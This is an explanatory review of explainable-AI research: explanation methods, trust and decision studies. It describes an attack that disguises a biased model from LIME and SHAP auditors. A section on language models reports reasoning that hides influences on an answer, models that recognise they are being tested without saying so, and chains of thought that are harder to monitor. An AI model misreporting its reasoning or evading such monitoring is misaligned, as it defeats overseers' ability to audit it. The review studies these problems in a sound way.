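LIME and SHAP both query the model on altered versions of a case, and many of these look nothing like real cases. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how a dishonest developer could exploit this:

1. Make altered copies of real records in the way LIME or SHAP does.
2. Train a detector to tell the altered copies from the real records.
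3. When the detector judges a record to be real, pass it to a biased model.
4. When it judges a record to be altered, pass it to a harmless model.

The biased model makes decisions about real people, while the explanation mostly describes the harmless one. In a test on 1,000 German loan applicants, the biased model used only gender and the harmless one used the loan rate as a percentage of income. LIME ranked the harmless feature first for 91% of the applicants held back for testing, and SHAP failed to rank gender first for 85%. When the biased model judged criminal defendants by race alone, the attack succeeded in 100% of cases against LIME and 84% against SHAP.

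SHAP was harder to fool completely because its attributions must add up to a fixed total, which tends to spread credit over several features. When the harmless model used two features instead of one, the attack on SHAP in the defendant data succeeded only 67% of the time. Deceiving SHAP also had a drawback for the attacker, because the disguised model departed from the biased one in a fifth of the loan decisions, whereas the version built to deceive LIME never did.

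An auditor might detect the attack by checking whether LIME and SHAP disagree, because a model built to deceive LIME did not deceive SHAP. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence. A simpler check is to count approvals by gender, which would have revealed the bias without any explanation method because the disguised models still discriminated against real people. This check matters when a bank buys its model from a vendor, because SHAP charts that show no bias are weak evidence of fairness if the vendor knew the bank would use SHAP.

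### What attributions cannot reveal

Attributions can also mislead when everyone is honest. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions sum to the difference between the baseline and the prediction, which is SHAP's additivity property. It is linear if, when a model simply adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's own effect.

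A one-feature example shows the difficulty. Suppose three models predict default only from the share of the credit limit that an applicant uses. The baseline applicant uses none of the limit, and the applicant in question uses 50%.

| Share of limit used | 0% | 40% | 50% | 60% | Attribution at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk under model A | 10% | 26% | 30% | 34% | +20 points |
| Risk under model B | 10% | 35% | 30% | 25% | +20 points |
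| Risk under model C | 10% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 0 points |

Models A and B have the same attribution, but paying the balance down to 40% would lower this applicant's risk under model A and raise it under model B. Under model C the attribution is zero, although the risk changes with every payment. The attribution depends only on the risks at 0% and 50%, so it doesn't show how the risk changes near 50%.

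Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this problem is general. For any behaviour near a case and any attribution value, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains one with both. Suppose a user tries to infer from the attribution whether raising a feature would raise the output. Sensitivity is the chance of a correct "yes" and specificity the chance of a correct "no", each for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

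sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

and a coin toss already achieves 1. A user who knows only the attribution therefore has no guarantee of doing better than guessing. The result has practical consequences, because Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that read Shapley values near zero as showing that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival.

The theorem applies to flexible models such as neural networks, but not to linear models. It concerns the worst case, so attributions may still work well enough on ordinary trained networks. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used attributions to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad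 and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was near chance on images.

They propose deciding what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. An officer who wonders whether a lower card balance would help can enter one and read the new score. Harder questions take more queries. In one of their examples, checking whether a model responds to a small change in any of ten features takes about 20,000 runs to reach over 90% sensitivity with no false alarms. That many runs is trivial for a small credit model but requires a lot of computation for a very large one.

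*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are collinear, meaning that they carry overlapping information. Income and monthly rent might be such a pair. Two equally accurate models could rely on different ones, so a ranking that is faithful to each model may flip when the bank retrains. An officer who learned last year that income matters more than rent might see the reverse this year, though nothing about borrowers had changed. A ranking that never flips will be wrong about one of the models. Declaring a tie avoids both problems but leaves the ranking incomplete.

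### "How do I fool you?"

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested whether a misleading explanation could lead people to trust a model they would reject if they saw the model itself. They studied bail decisions in the United States, where a judge must decide whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime if released. The data covered about 32,000 defendants and 37 features.

They first asked 47 law students, who all knew at least something about bail decisions, which features a model should and should not use. The students' top choices to leave out were race and gender, and their top choices to include were earlier jail terms and earlier failures to appear in court.

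The researchers then built a model that went against the students' preferences by using race and gender and ignoring the two features the students most wanted. One rule classed an African American man who paid no rent as risky. The model was 83% accurate on new cases. Because the "black box" was in fact a readable set of if-then rules, the researchers could show some participants the model itself and find out whether they would accept it.

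They also generated three explanations, each a set of rules that imitated the model's outputs. They controlled which features the rules could use, and kept fidelity at 97% or more so that differences in accuracy could not explain differences in trust. Forty-one of the students each saw either the model or one explanation, chosen at random. The researchers warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, and asked whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

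| What the participant saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with all four features | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of the four | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the wanted features | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

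The misleading explanations could match the model so closely because other features stood in for race and gender. Participants' written reasons were consistent with the trust results, as they were mostly about whether race and gender appeared in the explanation. When an explanation disclosed these features, trust was only 10%, so an explanation alone did not reassure people.

The 41 people were in four groups of only about ten, and 9.1% would be one person in eleven. The gap between 70% and 88% could easily be chance, but the gap between both of these and 10% is too large to dismiss. The participants were students deciding whether to deploy a model, not judges deciding cases. Because Lakkaraju and Bastani designed the explanations to hide the problem, the study shows what a dishonest vendor could achieve but doesn't estimate how often ordinary explanations mislead.

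The remaining six students could explore different explanations interactively, for example by asking how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted the model. Six people is a very small sample, but the result suggests that being able to ask questions gives some protection against being misled.

### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin went further in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), arguing that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models instead. Slack and colleagues summarise her as saying that post-hoc explanations are unreliable because they need not be faithful and because they present correlations instead of the original computation. Rudin also argues that an explanation that completely matched the model's computation would be the model, so the bank could use it directly. Any other explanation, she argues,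 is wrong in some cases, and a person facing a particular decision can't tell whether theirs is one of them.

The bail study supports part of this. When participants could read the model's rules, nearly all of them rejected it. But readability does not guarantee fairness. The explanation that led 88% of participants to trust the model was also a readable set of rules, and it agreed with the objectionable model in 98% of cases. A court that adopted those rules as its interpretable model would treat almost every defendant as the objectionable model did, but people reading the rules would see no mention of race.

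The usual reply to Rudin is that complex models are more accurate. Rudin answers that for tabular data with meaningful features the difference is often small. Krishna and colleagues happened to publish figures that bear on this, because they trained several models in order to explain them:

| Model | Accuracy on defendants' risk category | Accuracy on German credit risk |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (a kind of linear model) | 84% | 74% |
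| Random forest | 82% | 75% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 83% | 69% |
| Neural network | 84% | 70% |

The readable model did about as well as the best black box on both tasks. The credit test used only 200 applicants, so differences of a few points may be chance, and more careful tuning might have helped the complex models. Two datasets can't show that the result holds for every bank, but they do show that a bank should train a readable model and measure any loss of accuracy rather than assume one.

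The reply is stronger for images and text. A rule about the brightness of one pixel would mean nothing to a radiologist, because the useful patterns are combinations of pixels that the network learns. Researchers have designed image models that classify by comparing an image with stored examples, so black boxes are not the only option for images. For general language work, though, no readable model performs nearly as well as a large language model.

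Organisations also cite secrecy as a reason. A vendor that sells risk scores may not want competitors to copy its model, and a short rule list is easy to copy. A bank might therefore have only post-hoc explanations to go on, but the vendor's secrecy is no reason to believe them. If anything, it is a reason for more caution, because the attack on LIME and SHAP is most plausible where a vendor has something to hide.

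Finally, an approximate explanation can still be useful. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* treats explanations as "signals to be used alongside other debugging, validation, and verification approaches". LIME helped to expose the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow. A developer who sees such a heatmap can test the suspicion with new photographs, so a false lead wastes only a little time. A refused applicant usually cannot test the explanation. Rudin's argument therefore seems strongest where the data are tabular and the explanation has to justify a single decision, and weakest where experts use explanations to decide what to check next.

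### Do language models state their real reasons?

Many current language models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Unlike an explanation added afterwards, this reasoning can affect the answer, but it can still misdescribe how the model reached that answer. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that biases in a prompt could change a model's answers without appearing in the stated reasoning.

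The standard test is to add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer C. If the model switches its answer to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. Chen and colleagues ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they found Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where a hint changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

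Young repeated the test with 498 questions on 12 models with openly available weights. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. Models disclosed an expert's or user's suggested answer in 53.9% of cases, but "consistency" hints in only 35.5%.

The more important result for ordinary users is that, in a keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. A loan officer who reads only the answer and its short justification could miss an influence that is plain in the reasoning text. All these rates depend on what researchers count as a mention. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between models mean little. The test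 also looks for only one planted influence, and a chain of thought that mentions the hint may still be wrong about everything else.

Faithfulness seems to depend on whether the model can do the task without written steps. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model can't. It also cites work by Boppana and colleagues on "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps producing steps long after its answer is fixed. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also links the causal role of the reasoning to the difficulty of the task. A routine credit decision at a bank may be easy enough for a language model to make without the written steps. If so, the reasons shown on the screen may have had little effect on the decision.

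The bank can check some of these reasons by changing the facts they mention and running the case again. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be self-consistent, describes a version of this test that changes the factors presented as decisive in a chain of thought. Developers could also train models to pass this test, to make their stated reasons more faithful.

Written reasoning may become less informative as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's update also says that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain networks completely and towards tools that can help with safety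 within 6 to 18 months.

One approach translates a model's internal activity into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. The first describes in words an activation, which is a list of numbers from inside the model being explained. The second tries to reconstruct those numbers from the description alone. If the reconstruction is good, the description must have carried much of the information. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, this method revealed cases in which the model's internal activity indicated that it was being tested, although its written output did not mention this.

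The training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions, so a description could help the second model recover the numbers and still mislead a human reader. This resembles the gap between fidelity and faithfulness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their audit findings with independent methods. Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on tools that turn activity into text, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

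## Do explanations make people trust a model more?

On average, people who find an AI system better explained also report slightly more trust in it, but experiments that add an explanation and measure the change have given mixed results. The broadest evidence comes from a meta-analysis by Atf and Lewis, which combined the results of 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024. They estimated the correlation between explainability and trust at about 0.20, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.17 to 0.22.

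### What a correlation of 0.2 means

A correlation of 0 means no linear relation and a correlation of 1 means a perfect one. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with the other, so a correlation of 0.2 corresponds to only 4%. Suppose 200 loan officers rate how well their bank explains its model and how much they trust it. If the ratings follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.2, about 56 of the 100 officers who rated the explanations higher would also be in the more trusting half, compared with 44 of the other 100.

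Atf and Lewis call the relation "moderate" in their abstract and "weak" in parts of the text. "Weak" is the better description because they classify anything from 0.1 to 0.3 as weak.

The correlation also varies widely between studies. I², which estimates the share of this variation that isn't due to chance, is 78%. The variance that Atf and Lewis report implies that the true correlation would range from about 0 to nearly 0.4 in most settings, so a bank can't assume that the average would hold for its own officers. Thirty of the studies used model-agnostic methods such as SHAP and LIME, but 25 used intrinsically interpretable models, so the average isn't specific to post-hoc explanations.

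Sixty of the studies measured trust with surveys and questionnaires. Atf and Lewis describe the other 30 as qualitative, using methods such as interviews and observation, although they also say they excluded qualitative studies without statistics. Both statements can be true if all 30 reported statistics, but it is hard to see how an interview study would provide a correlation to pool.

A larger problem is that a correlation does not show that explanations cause trust. An officer who already likes the model may rate both its explanations and its reliability highly. To find out how explanations affect trust, researchers have to give them to some people and not to others.

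### Experiments that add an explanation

In one such experiment, adding explanations had no detectable effect on trust, although explainability and trust were correlated in the same data. In *Explanation matters*, Hamm, Klesel and colleagues (2023) recruited people through a large insurance company and asked them to spot forgeries among 20 pairs of signatures. A neural network gave advice, which was right for 16 pairs. A randomly chosen group also saw SHAP values as colours on the signature, with red for pixels that suggested a forgery and green for those that suggested a genuine signature.

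The two groups reported about the same trust, but across both groups, people who felt that the system had made its reasoning clear trusted it more. Ratings of clarity accounted for about 13% of the variation in trust, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.36, which is well above the average in the meta-analysis. People who enjoyed the task also gave higher ratings for clarity, so a good overall impression of the system may partly explain why clarity and trust rose together.

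Hamm and colleagues analysed only 79 people in the experiment, too few to rule out a small effect. They had excluded 27 of the 67 people in the SHAP group for hardly using the slider that adjusted the colours. This left the more engaged participants, which should, if anything, have favoured the explanations. The colours may also not have explained much. The groups did not differ significantly on the main scale for clarity, and only one question, about whether the system made its reasoning clear, showed a difference (4.65 against 3.74 out of 7).

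If people find charts and colours hard to read, a written explanation might help. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people seven charts from methods such as SHAP and LIME, on subjects including credit risk, heart attacks and faulty circuit boards. Each person saw every chart twice, once alone and once with a text by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol, in random order, and rated their trust in the prediction from 1 to 5 each time.

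Average trust rose from 3.76 without the text to 4.01 with it. The estimated gain was 0.255 points, equivalent to about one rating in four moving up by one step. Trust rose in all seven scenarios, though in one the rise could have been due to chance. In an earlier run with 63 other people and texts from an older model, GPT-4o, the gain was 0.30 points.

Most of the gain in trust went together with a gain in how well people felt they understood the model. Truss and colleagues asked people to rate the statement "I understand how the model works", but did not test whether anyone understood it better. The result fits the idea that explanations build trust through understanding, but the researchers acknowledge that their analysis does not establish a causal mechanism.

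The researchers also prompted GPT-5.6 Sol to include in the texts any relevant accuracy improvements from the source studies. The text about circuit boards therefore reported that heatmaps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%, which was missing from the chart-only version. Evidence that a tool works is a good reason to trust it, whether or not one understands the model, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that evidence from the effect of the explanation. Since everyone saw the charts, it also can't show whether a chart builds more trust than a prediction alone.

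*Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) compared explanations with a baseline for a system that uses Bayesian optimisation to search for good settings by trial. Total scores on a trust questionnaire rose whether the explanation was given as rules, a picture or sentences. Scores for familiarity and general propensity to trust also rose. An explanation of one system should hardly change how trusting a person is in general, so part of the increase may reflect growing ease with the task.

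The gains may be small partly because people often trust a model before anyone explains it. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) cites earlier research in which people tended to trust algorithmic recommendations without being told how the algorithm worked. In the experiment by Truss and colleagues, trust was already close to 4 out of 5 with the chart alone, which left limited room for improvement.

### Longer and more detailed explanations

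Longer explanations can make people more confident in an answer without giving them better grounds to be. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read language models' answers to test questions and estimate the chance that each was right. The explanations were arguments for the answers and did not necessarily describe how the models reached them.

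In the part of the study that varied length, 179 people saw answers with a long rationale, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the typical long text had 115 words, the short one 34, and an answer with no rationale about nine, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". People were more confident in answers with a short rationale than in those with none, and most confident in those with a long one.

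Steyvers and colleagues then measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones. Their measure is the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. People scored 0.54 with long rationales and 0.57 with none, a difference that could easily be chance. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78 in a related part of the study. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers to doubt, but readers got little of it from the texts.

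The opening words of the text made more difference. People gave lower estimates when it began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am sure". When the researchers simulated a system that chose this wording to match the model's internal probability, people's confidence followed the model's accuracy more closely. If a model is unsure about a loan applicant, telling the loan officer so might therefore be more useful than adding another paragraph of reasons.

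These results come from older models, which answered only 50% to 63% of the deliberately difficult questions correctly. Most participants also lacked the expertise to check the reasoning. An experienced officer could check more of it, although experts have biases of their own.

More detail can also make explanations less effective. *Demystifying AI for the workforce* (Yang, Lu and Cooke, 2025) tested this on 1,107 gig workers, who delivered food for a large Chinese platform, according to the Journal of Management Studies' *When AI Becomes Your Boss*. Workers accepted an AI decision more readily when the explanation was local rather than global, and when it was counterfactual rather than a factual account of what had led to the actual result. But explanations that were both local and counterfactual could overwhelm workers, which reduced these benefits.

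The journal's article gives the example of a rider whose rating has dropped. A rider in traffic can't use a message about a 15% rise in "latency" relative to the global average, but can easily follow advice to accept the next two orders within 30 seconds. That advice doesn't explain why the rating fell, though. A platform could win more acceptance with such messages without improving riders' understanding of the model.

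Yang and colleagues compared kinds of explanation with one another, so their results do not show whether any explanation is better than none. They also mainly measured acceptance, which differs from trust. Macquarie University's *TMI AI* (2026) describes the overload as reducing trust, but also notes that many gig workers have no human manager to appeal to. A rider in that position may accept a decision without trusting the system that made it.

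The online participants who read Steyvers and colleagues' long rationales had little at stake, while the gig workers were judging decisions like those that affect their own pay. This may be why extra material impressed the online participants but overloaded the gig workers.

### What people base their trust on

People can judge at least two things about an explanation: whether it describes the model faithfully and whether its reasons look sensible. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Han, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2023) separated the two in a study of 22 computer science students and 22 doctors. The participants looked at chest X-rays with highlighted areas that had supposedly influenced a model's output. They also received a score between 0 and 1 for how faithful the explanation was, and a short introduction on how to read it.

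The researchers invented the explanations, so they could combine high or low faithfulness with relevant or irrelevant areas of the lung. They told participants that every model was 97% accurate. Participants then rated each model from −2 (reject) to +2 (recommend). The table shows the average change in that rating when either faithfulness or relevance improved and the other stayed the same.

| Improvement in the explanation | Other property | Doctors | Students |
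|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant area highlighted, not an irrelevant one | High faithfulness | +1.81 | +0.23 |
| Relevant area highlighted, not an irrelevant one | Low faithfulness | +1.11 | 0.00 |
| High faithfulness, not low | Relevant area | +0.82 | +0.32 |
| High faithfulness, not low | Irrelevant area | +0.11 | +0.09 |

After correction for the number of tests, only the doctors' responses to the highlighted area (+1.81 and +1.11) were statistically significant. The same pattern appeared in two tasks with butterflies, which the researchers taught some participants to tell apart. People who knew the subject consistently favoured models whose explanations matched what they knew.

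Han and colleagues also conclude that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness, but the evidence is much weaker. Only one of four comparisons was significant, and it came from doctors judging butterflies they had not learned to distinguish. Laypeople in the study also had little to go on except the faithfulness score, which a bank's screen would not normally show.

The doctors' approach is sensible when the explanation is faithful, because a doctor has good reason to reject a model that relies on the wrong part of the lung. They were wrong to be reassured by a relevant highlight even when the score showed that the explanation barely described the model. An experienced loan officer could make the same mistake with a list of familiar reasons for refusing a loan.

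Sometimes the details of an explanation hardly affect trust. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents used a digital tool that calculated their carbon footprints. Residents appreciated the detailed account of the calculations, but it did little to change their trust in the tool, which came mostly from knowing that researchers, not a for-profit company, had built it.

Even a reason that gives no information, which psychologists call a placebic reason, can make people more likely to agree to a request. In a 1978 experiment, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz had someone ask to go ahead of people at a photocopier. More people agreed when the request included the placebic reason "because I have to make copies" than when it included no reason. With a larger request, the placebic reason made no difference.

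In 2019, Eiband and colleagues tested real and placebic (empty) explanations in software that recommended meals, and people reported similar trust with both. With only 30 people in three groups, the study could easily have missed a difference. More worryingly, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) found that explanations from AI systems built to deceive could strengthen people's belief in misinformation.

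Even people with technical training sometimes trust explanations too much. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a study by Kaur and colleagues, who observed and surveyed data scientists using tools such as SHAP. Many misunderstood what SHAP values represent, yet used them to decide whether a model was ready to deploy. *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (2023) also reports a survey in which a large proportion of data scientists over-trusted explanations, especially those from widely used tools. It adds that people who have spent a long time building a model are more inclined to accept explanations that match their expectations.

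This matters to a bank because its data scientists often decide whether loan officers get a model. If the data scientists take a plausible SHAP chart as proof that the model is sound, the loan officers may reasonably but wrongly assume that an expert has checked it.

### When explanations lower trust

A fall in trust can mean that an explanation has worked. Atf and Lewis quote Rudin and colleagues, who argue that interpretable models can create distrust as well as trust: "They simply allow users to discern whether to trust them." In the bail study, for example, only 9.1% of the participants who could read the objectionable model's rules would have trusted it.

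Average trust is therefore a poor measure of success. Suppose a bank tests explanations on a good model and a poor one. Before seeing explanations, officers rate their trust in both models at 3.8 out of 5. Afterwards, they rate the good model 4.0 and the poor one 3.0. Average trust has fallen to 3.5, but the officers can now tell the models apart. If both ratings had risen to 4.2, the average would be higher, but the officers would still see no difference between the models and would trust the poor one more than before.

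*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) made this kind of comparison with classifiers that were 97%, 76% and 3% accurate. Explanations did not raise people's stated trust in any of them. They lowered trust in the best classifier and left trust in the worst unchanged, which narrowed the difference in trust between the two when it should have stayed wide. People distrusted the worst classifier whatever explanation they saw, presumably because its mistakes were obvious.

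People may have lost trust in the best classifier because its explanations looked strange. It relied on statistical patterns, while people tend to expect reasons like their own. A faithful explanation can therefore make an accurate model look worse than it is, and a misleading one can make a bad model look better.

Explanations for the 76% classifier looked better when judged by people's behaviour. When people could change their own answers after seeing the classifier's prediction, faithful explanations produced the highest rate of trust and random ones the highest rate of mistrust. Unlike the users of the meal software, these people responded to the content of the explanations. This may be because random explanations were easier to recognise as nonsense than empty but sensible-sounding ones.

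The form of an explanation can also lower trust in a good system. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) studied software agents that plan with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, and so are not black boxes. Full explanations lowered trust compared with no explanation, even though the system was trustworthy. Contrastive explanations, which state why the agent chose one action instead of another, produced higher trust than full ones. The paper suggests that the full explanations may have been too long or complex. It also cites an experiment by Kaptein and colleagues in which explanations made people less likely to follow a recommendation, perhaps because the explanations repeated what people already knew.

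However, participants did not consistently prefer the contrastive explanations. A bank that asked its officers which format they liked best might therefore choose one that made them trust a good model less.

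## Do explanations improve the decisions people make with a model?

Adding an explanation to a model's prediction improves people's decisions only slightly on average. Individual experiments range from clear gains to clear losses, and the effect depends largely on whether the prediction is right.

To measure the effect of explanations, researchers have to compare people who see a prediction and an explanation with people who see only the prediction. Suppose loan officers working alone decide 70 of 100 applications correctly, officers who see the model's risk score decide 78 correctly, and officers who see the score and the reasons for it decide 79 correctly. A bank that tested only the first and third groups would report a gain of nine correct decisions, although eight of them came from the score.

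Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed eight earlier experiments in which explained predictions had helped people. In all eight, the model alone did better than people working with it. In a test on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with an explained model, but the model alone was right 87% of the time. The explanations may have helped, but only by bringing people's accuracy closer to the model's.

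### The average effect

Haag combined 33 studies from 27 articles. In each study, people made decisions that were either correct or incorrect, and different people worked under different conditions. Few experiments could test whether explanations improve decisions, and Haag excluded 82 reports because they had no suitable control group.

Because the studies used different tasks, Haag expressed each result as a standardised mean difference. This is the difference between two groups' average accuracy divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals in a group vary. People who saw predictions with explanations did better than people with no support by 0.52 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76, about 4,600 participants). They did better than people who saw only the predictions by 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16, about 7,700 participants), so most of the benefit came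 from the predictions rather than the explanations.

How much an effect of 0.09 matters in practice depends on how much people's accuracy varies. In the experiments collected in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), the standard deviation was mostly between 5 and 12 percentage points, so 0.09 is about half a point to one point of accuracy. A bank that handles 10,000 applications a year would get roughly 50 to 100 more of them right. The average officer with explanations would be more accurate than about 54% of the officers without them.

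Even this may be too generous. Haag rated each study's risk of bias with a standard checklist for randomised trials, which covers matters such as how researchers assigned people to groups and whether they reported results selectively. Haag rated 17 studies as low risk, 12 as raising some concerns and four as high risk.

| Studies comparing explained predictions with predictions alone | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
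|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| All except high risk | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |
| Feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar cases | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

The four high-risk studies, which are the weakest, reported the largest benefits, and without them the average is no longer clearly different from zero. Their estimate of 0.28 is uncertain because there are so few of them. The low-risk studies are the best guide, and their estimate of 0.05 is equivalent to about a quarter to two-thirds of a percentage point.

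Feature attributions are the only type of explanation with an interval above zero, but this doesn't show that a bank should choose them over counterfactuals, because the differences between the types are well within what chance could produce. The intervals for similar cases and counterfactuals are so wide that either type could be somewhat better or worse than attributions. Haag suggests that the fit between an explanation and a task matters more than the type. A counterfactual, for instance, may suit someone exploring a problem better than someone who has to classify cases quickly.

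The results also vary more than chance would explain, mostly because of a few unusual comparisons. When Haag removed the five most extreme comparisons, the average effect hardly changed (0.10), but the share of variation not due to chance fell from 50% to 15%. Most experiments therefore found a similarly small effect.

Schemmer and colleagues had reached a similar result with only nine articles. They estimated that predictions with explanations had an advantage of 0.59 over no support and 0.07 (interval −0.15 to 0.30) over predictions alone. They calculated that the true effect in a new setting could plausibly lie between −0.59 and 0.74, so an organisation could not know in advance whether explanations would help its own staff.

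They also found that, compared with no support, predictions with explanations helped people a good deal with text (0.72) but not with tables of data (0.01). This is discouraging for lenders, because credit records are usually tables. Six of the eight comparisons with tables came from a single article about whether defendants would reoffend or break the terms of their release. The result may therefore be due more to the difficulty of predicting human behaviour than to the use of tables, but predicting loan defaults has the same difficulty.

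A broader meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI, with or without explanations. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone.

These averages measure only the accuracy of people's decisions. Haag left out studies in which people saw explanations only after finishing a task, so the 0.09 does not show whether explanations help people learn. Haag also could not test whether the effect depends on the model's accuracy, because too few studies reported that accuracy or it varied too little. Experiments that separate the model's right predictions from its wrong ones suggest that the effect does depend on it.

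### When the advice is right and when it is wrong

In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 257 medical students make 3,855 diagnoses with advice from an AI system that was right in 73% of cases. They found that explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the advice was wrong.

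*AI Transparency Paradox*, an undated draft about the same experiment, describes the procedure:

1. Each student read 15 cases, each with five possible diagnoses, and divided 100 percentage points among the five.
2. The student saw a suggestion from ChatGPT-4o. Randomly chosen students also saw a short explanation that listed the symptoms in favour of the suggestion.
3. The student divided the 100 points again, and earned more money for putting more of them on the right diagnosis.

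"Accuracy" here means the average probability that students gave to the right diagnosis. When the AI was right, accuracy was 87.4% without an explanation and 93.7% with one. When the AI was wrong, it was 14.3% without an explanation and 9.4% with one. Students therefore followed wrong advice most of the time even when it came without an explanation.

The effects were larger when the advice contradicted the student's initial diagnosis. Among students who began with the wrong diagnosis and then got right advice, 75% ended with the right answer without an explanation and 88% with one. Among students who began with the right diagnosis and then got wrong advice, 36% ended with the right answer without an explanation and 21% with one.

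From these shifts, the researchers inferred how accurate the students thought the AI was. When the AI was right, students without explanations acted as if it were right 84% of the time, and those with explanations as if it were right 88% of the time. When it was wrong, the figures were 76% and 79%. Explanations thus increased belief in correct and incorrect advice by similar amounts, which helped on balance only because most of the advice was correct.

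The explanations were a language model's arguments for its answer, as in the study by Steyvers and colleagues, so the results may not apply to methods such as SHAP.

### The break-even accuracy

The students' results can be turned into a simple rule. If the model is right with probability p, adding explanations changes average accuracy by

p × (gain when the model is right) − (1 − p) × (loss when the model is wrong)

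For the medical students, the change is 0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9, or about 3.3 points. The change is zero when p equals the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. Explanations do more harm than good with any model below this break-even accuracy.

The abstract of the draft gives smaller effects than the December 2025 version, and the difference matters for the result:

| Source of the figures | Gain when right | Loss when wrong | Break-even accuracy | Net change if the AI is right 80% of the time |
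|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 version | 6.3 points | 4.9 points | 44% | +4.1 points |
| Abstract of the undated draft | 4.3 points | 4.6 points | 52% | +2.5 points |

The larger figures seem more reliable, because they also appear in the draft's main table and fit its reported overall gain of about 3 points. By either set of figures, explanations would help on average with any model whose accuracy is clearly above 50%.

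However, average accuracy can improve even as human oversight gets worse. Suppose the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases. Explanations make students more accurate in those 80 and less accurate in the other 20, so the group becomes more accurate overall but catches fewer of the AI's errors. A hospital that employs doctors to catch those errors might reasonably prefer to go without explanations, even if average accuracy is lower.

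The rule also gives all mistakes equal weight. If the AI's errors tend to involve the most dangerous diseases, a loss should count for more than a gain. With the December 2025 figures and an AI that is right 80% of the time, explanations stop being worthwhile once each loss counts about five times as much as each gain.

The gain and the loss may also change with the model. People who use a very accurate model could stop checking it, which would make its remaining errors harder to catch. So a break-even point from students using an AI that was 73% accurate is only a rough guide to other settings.

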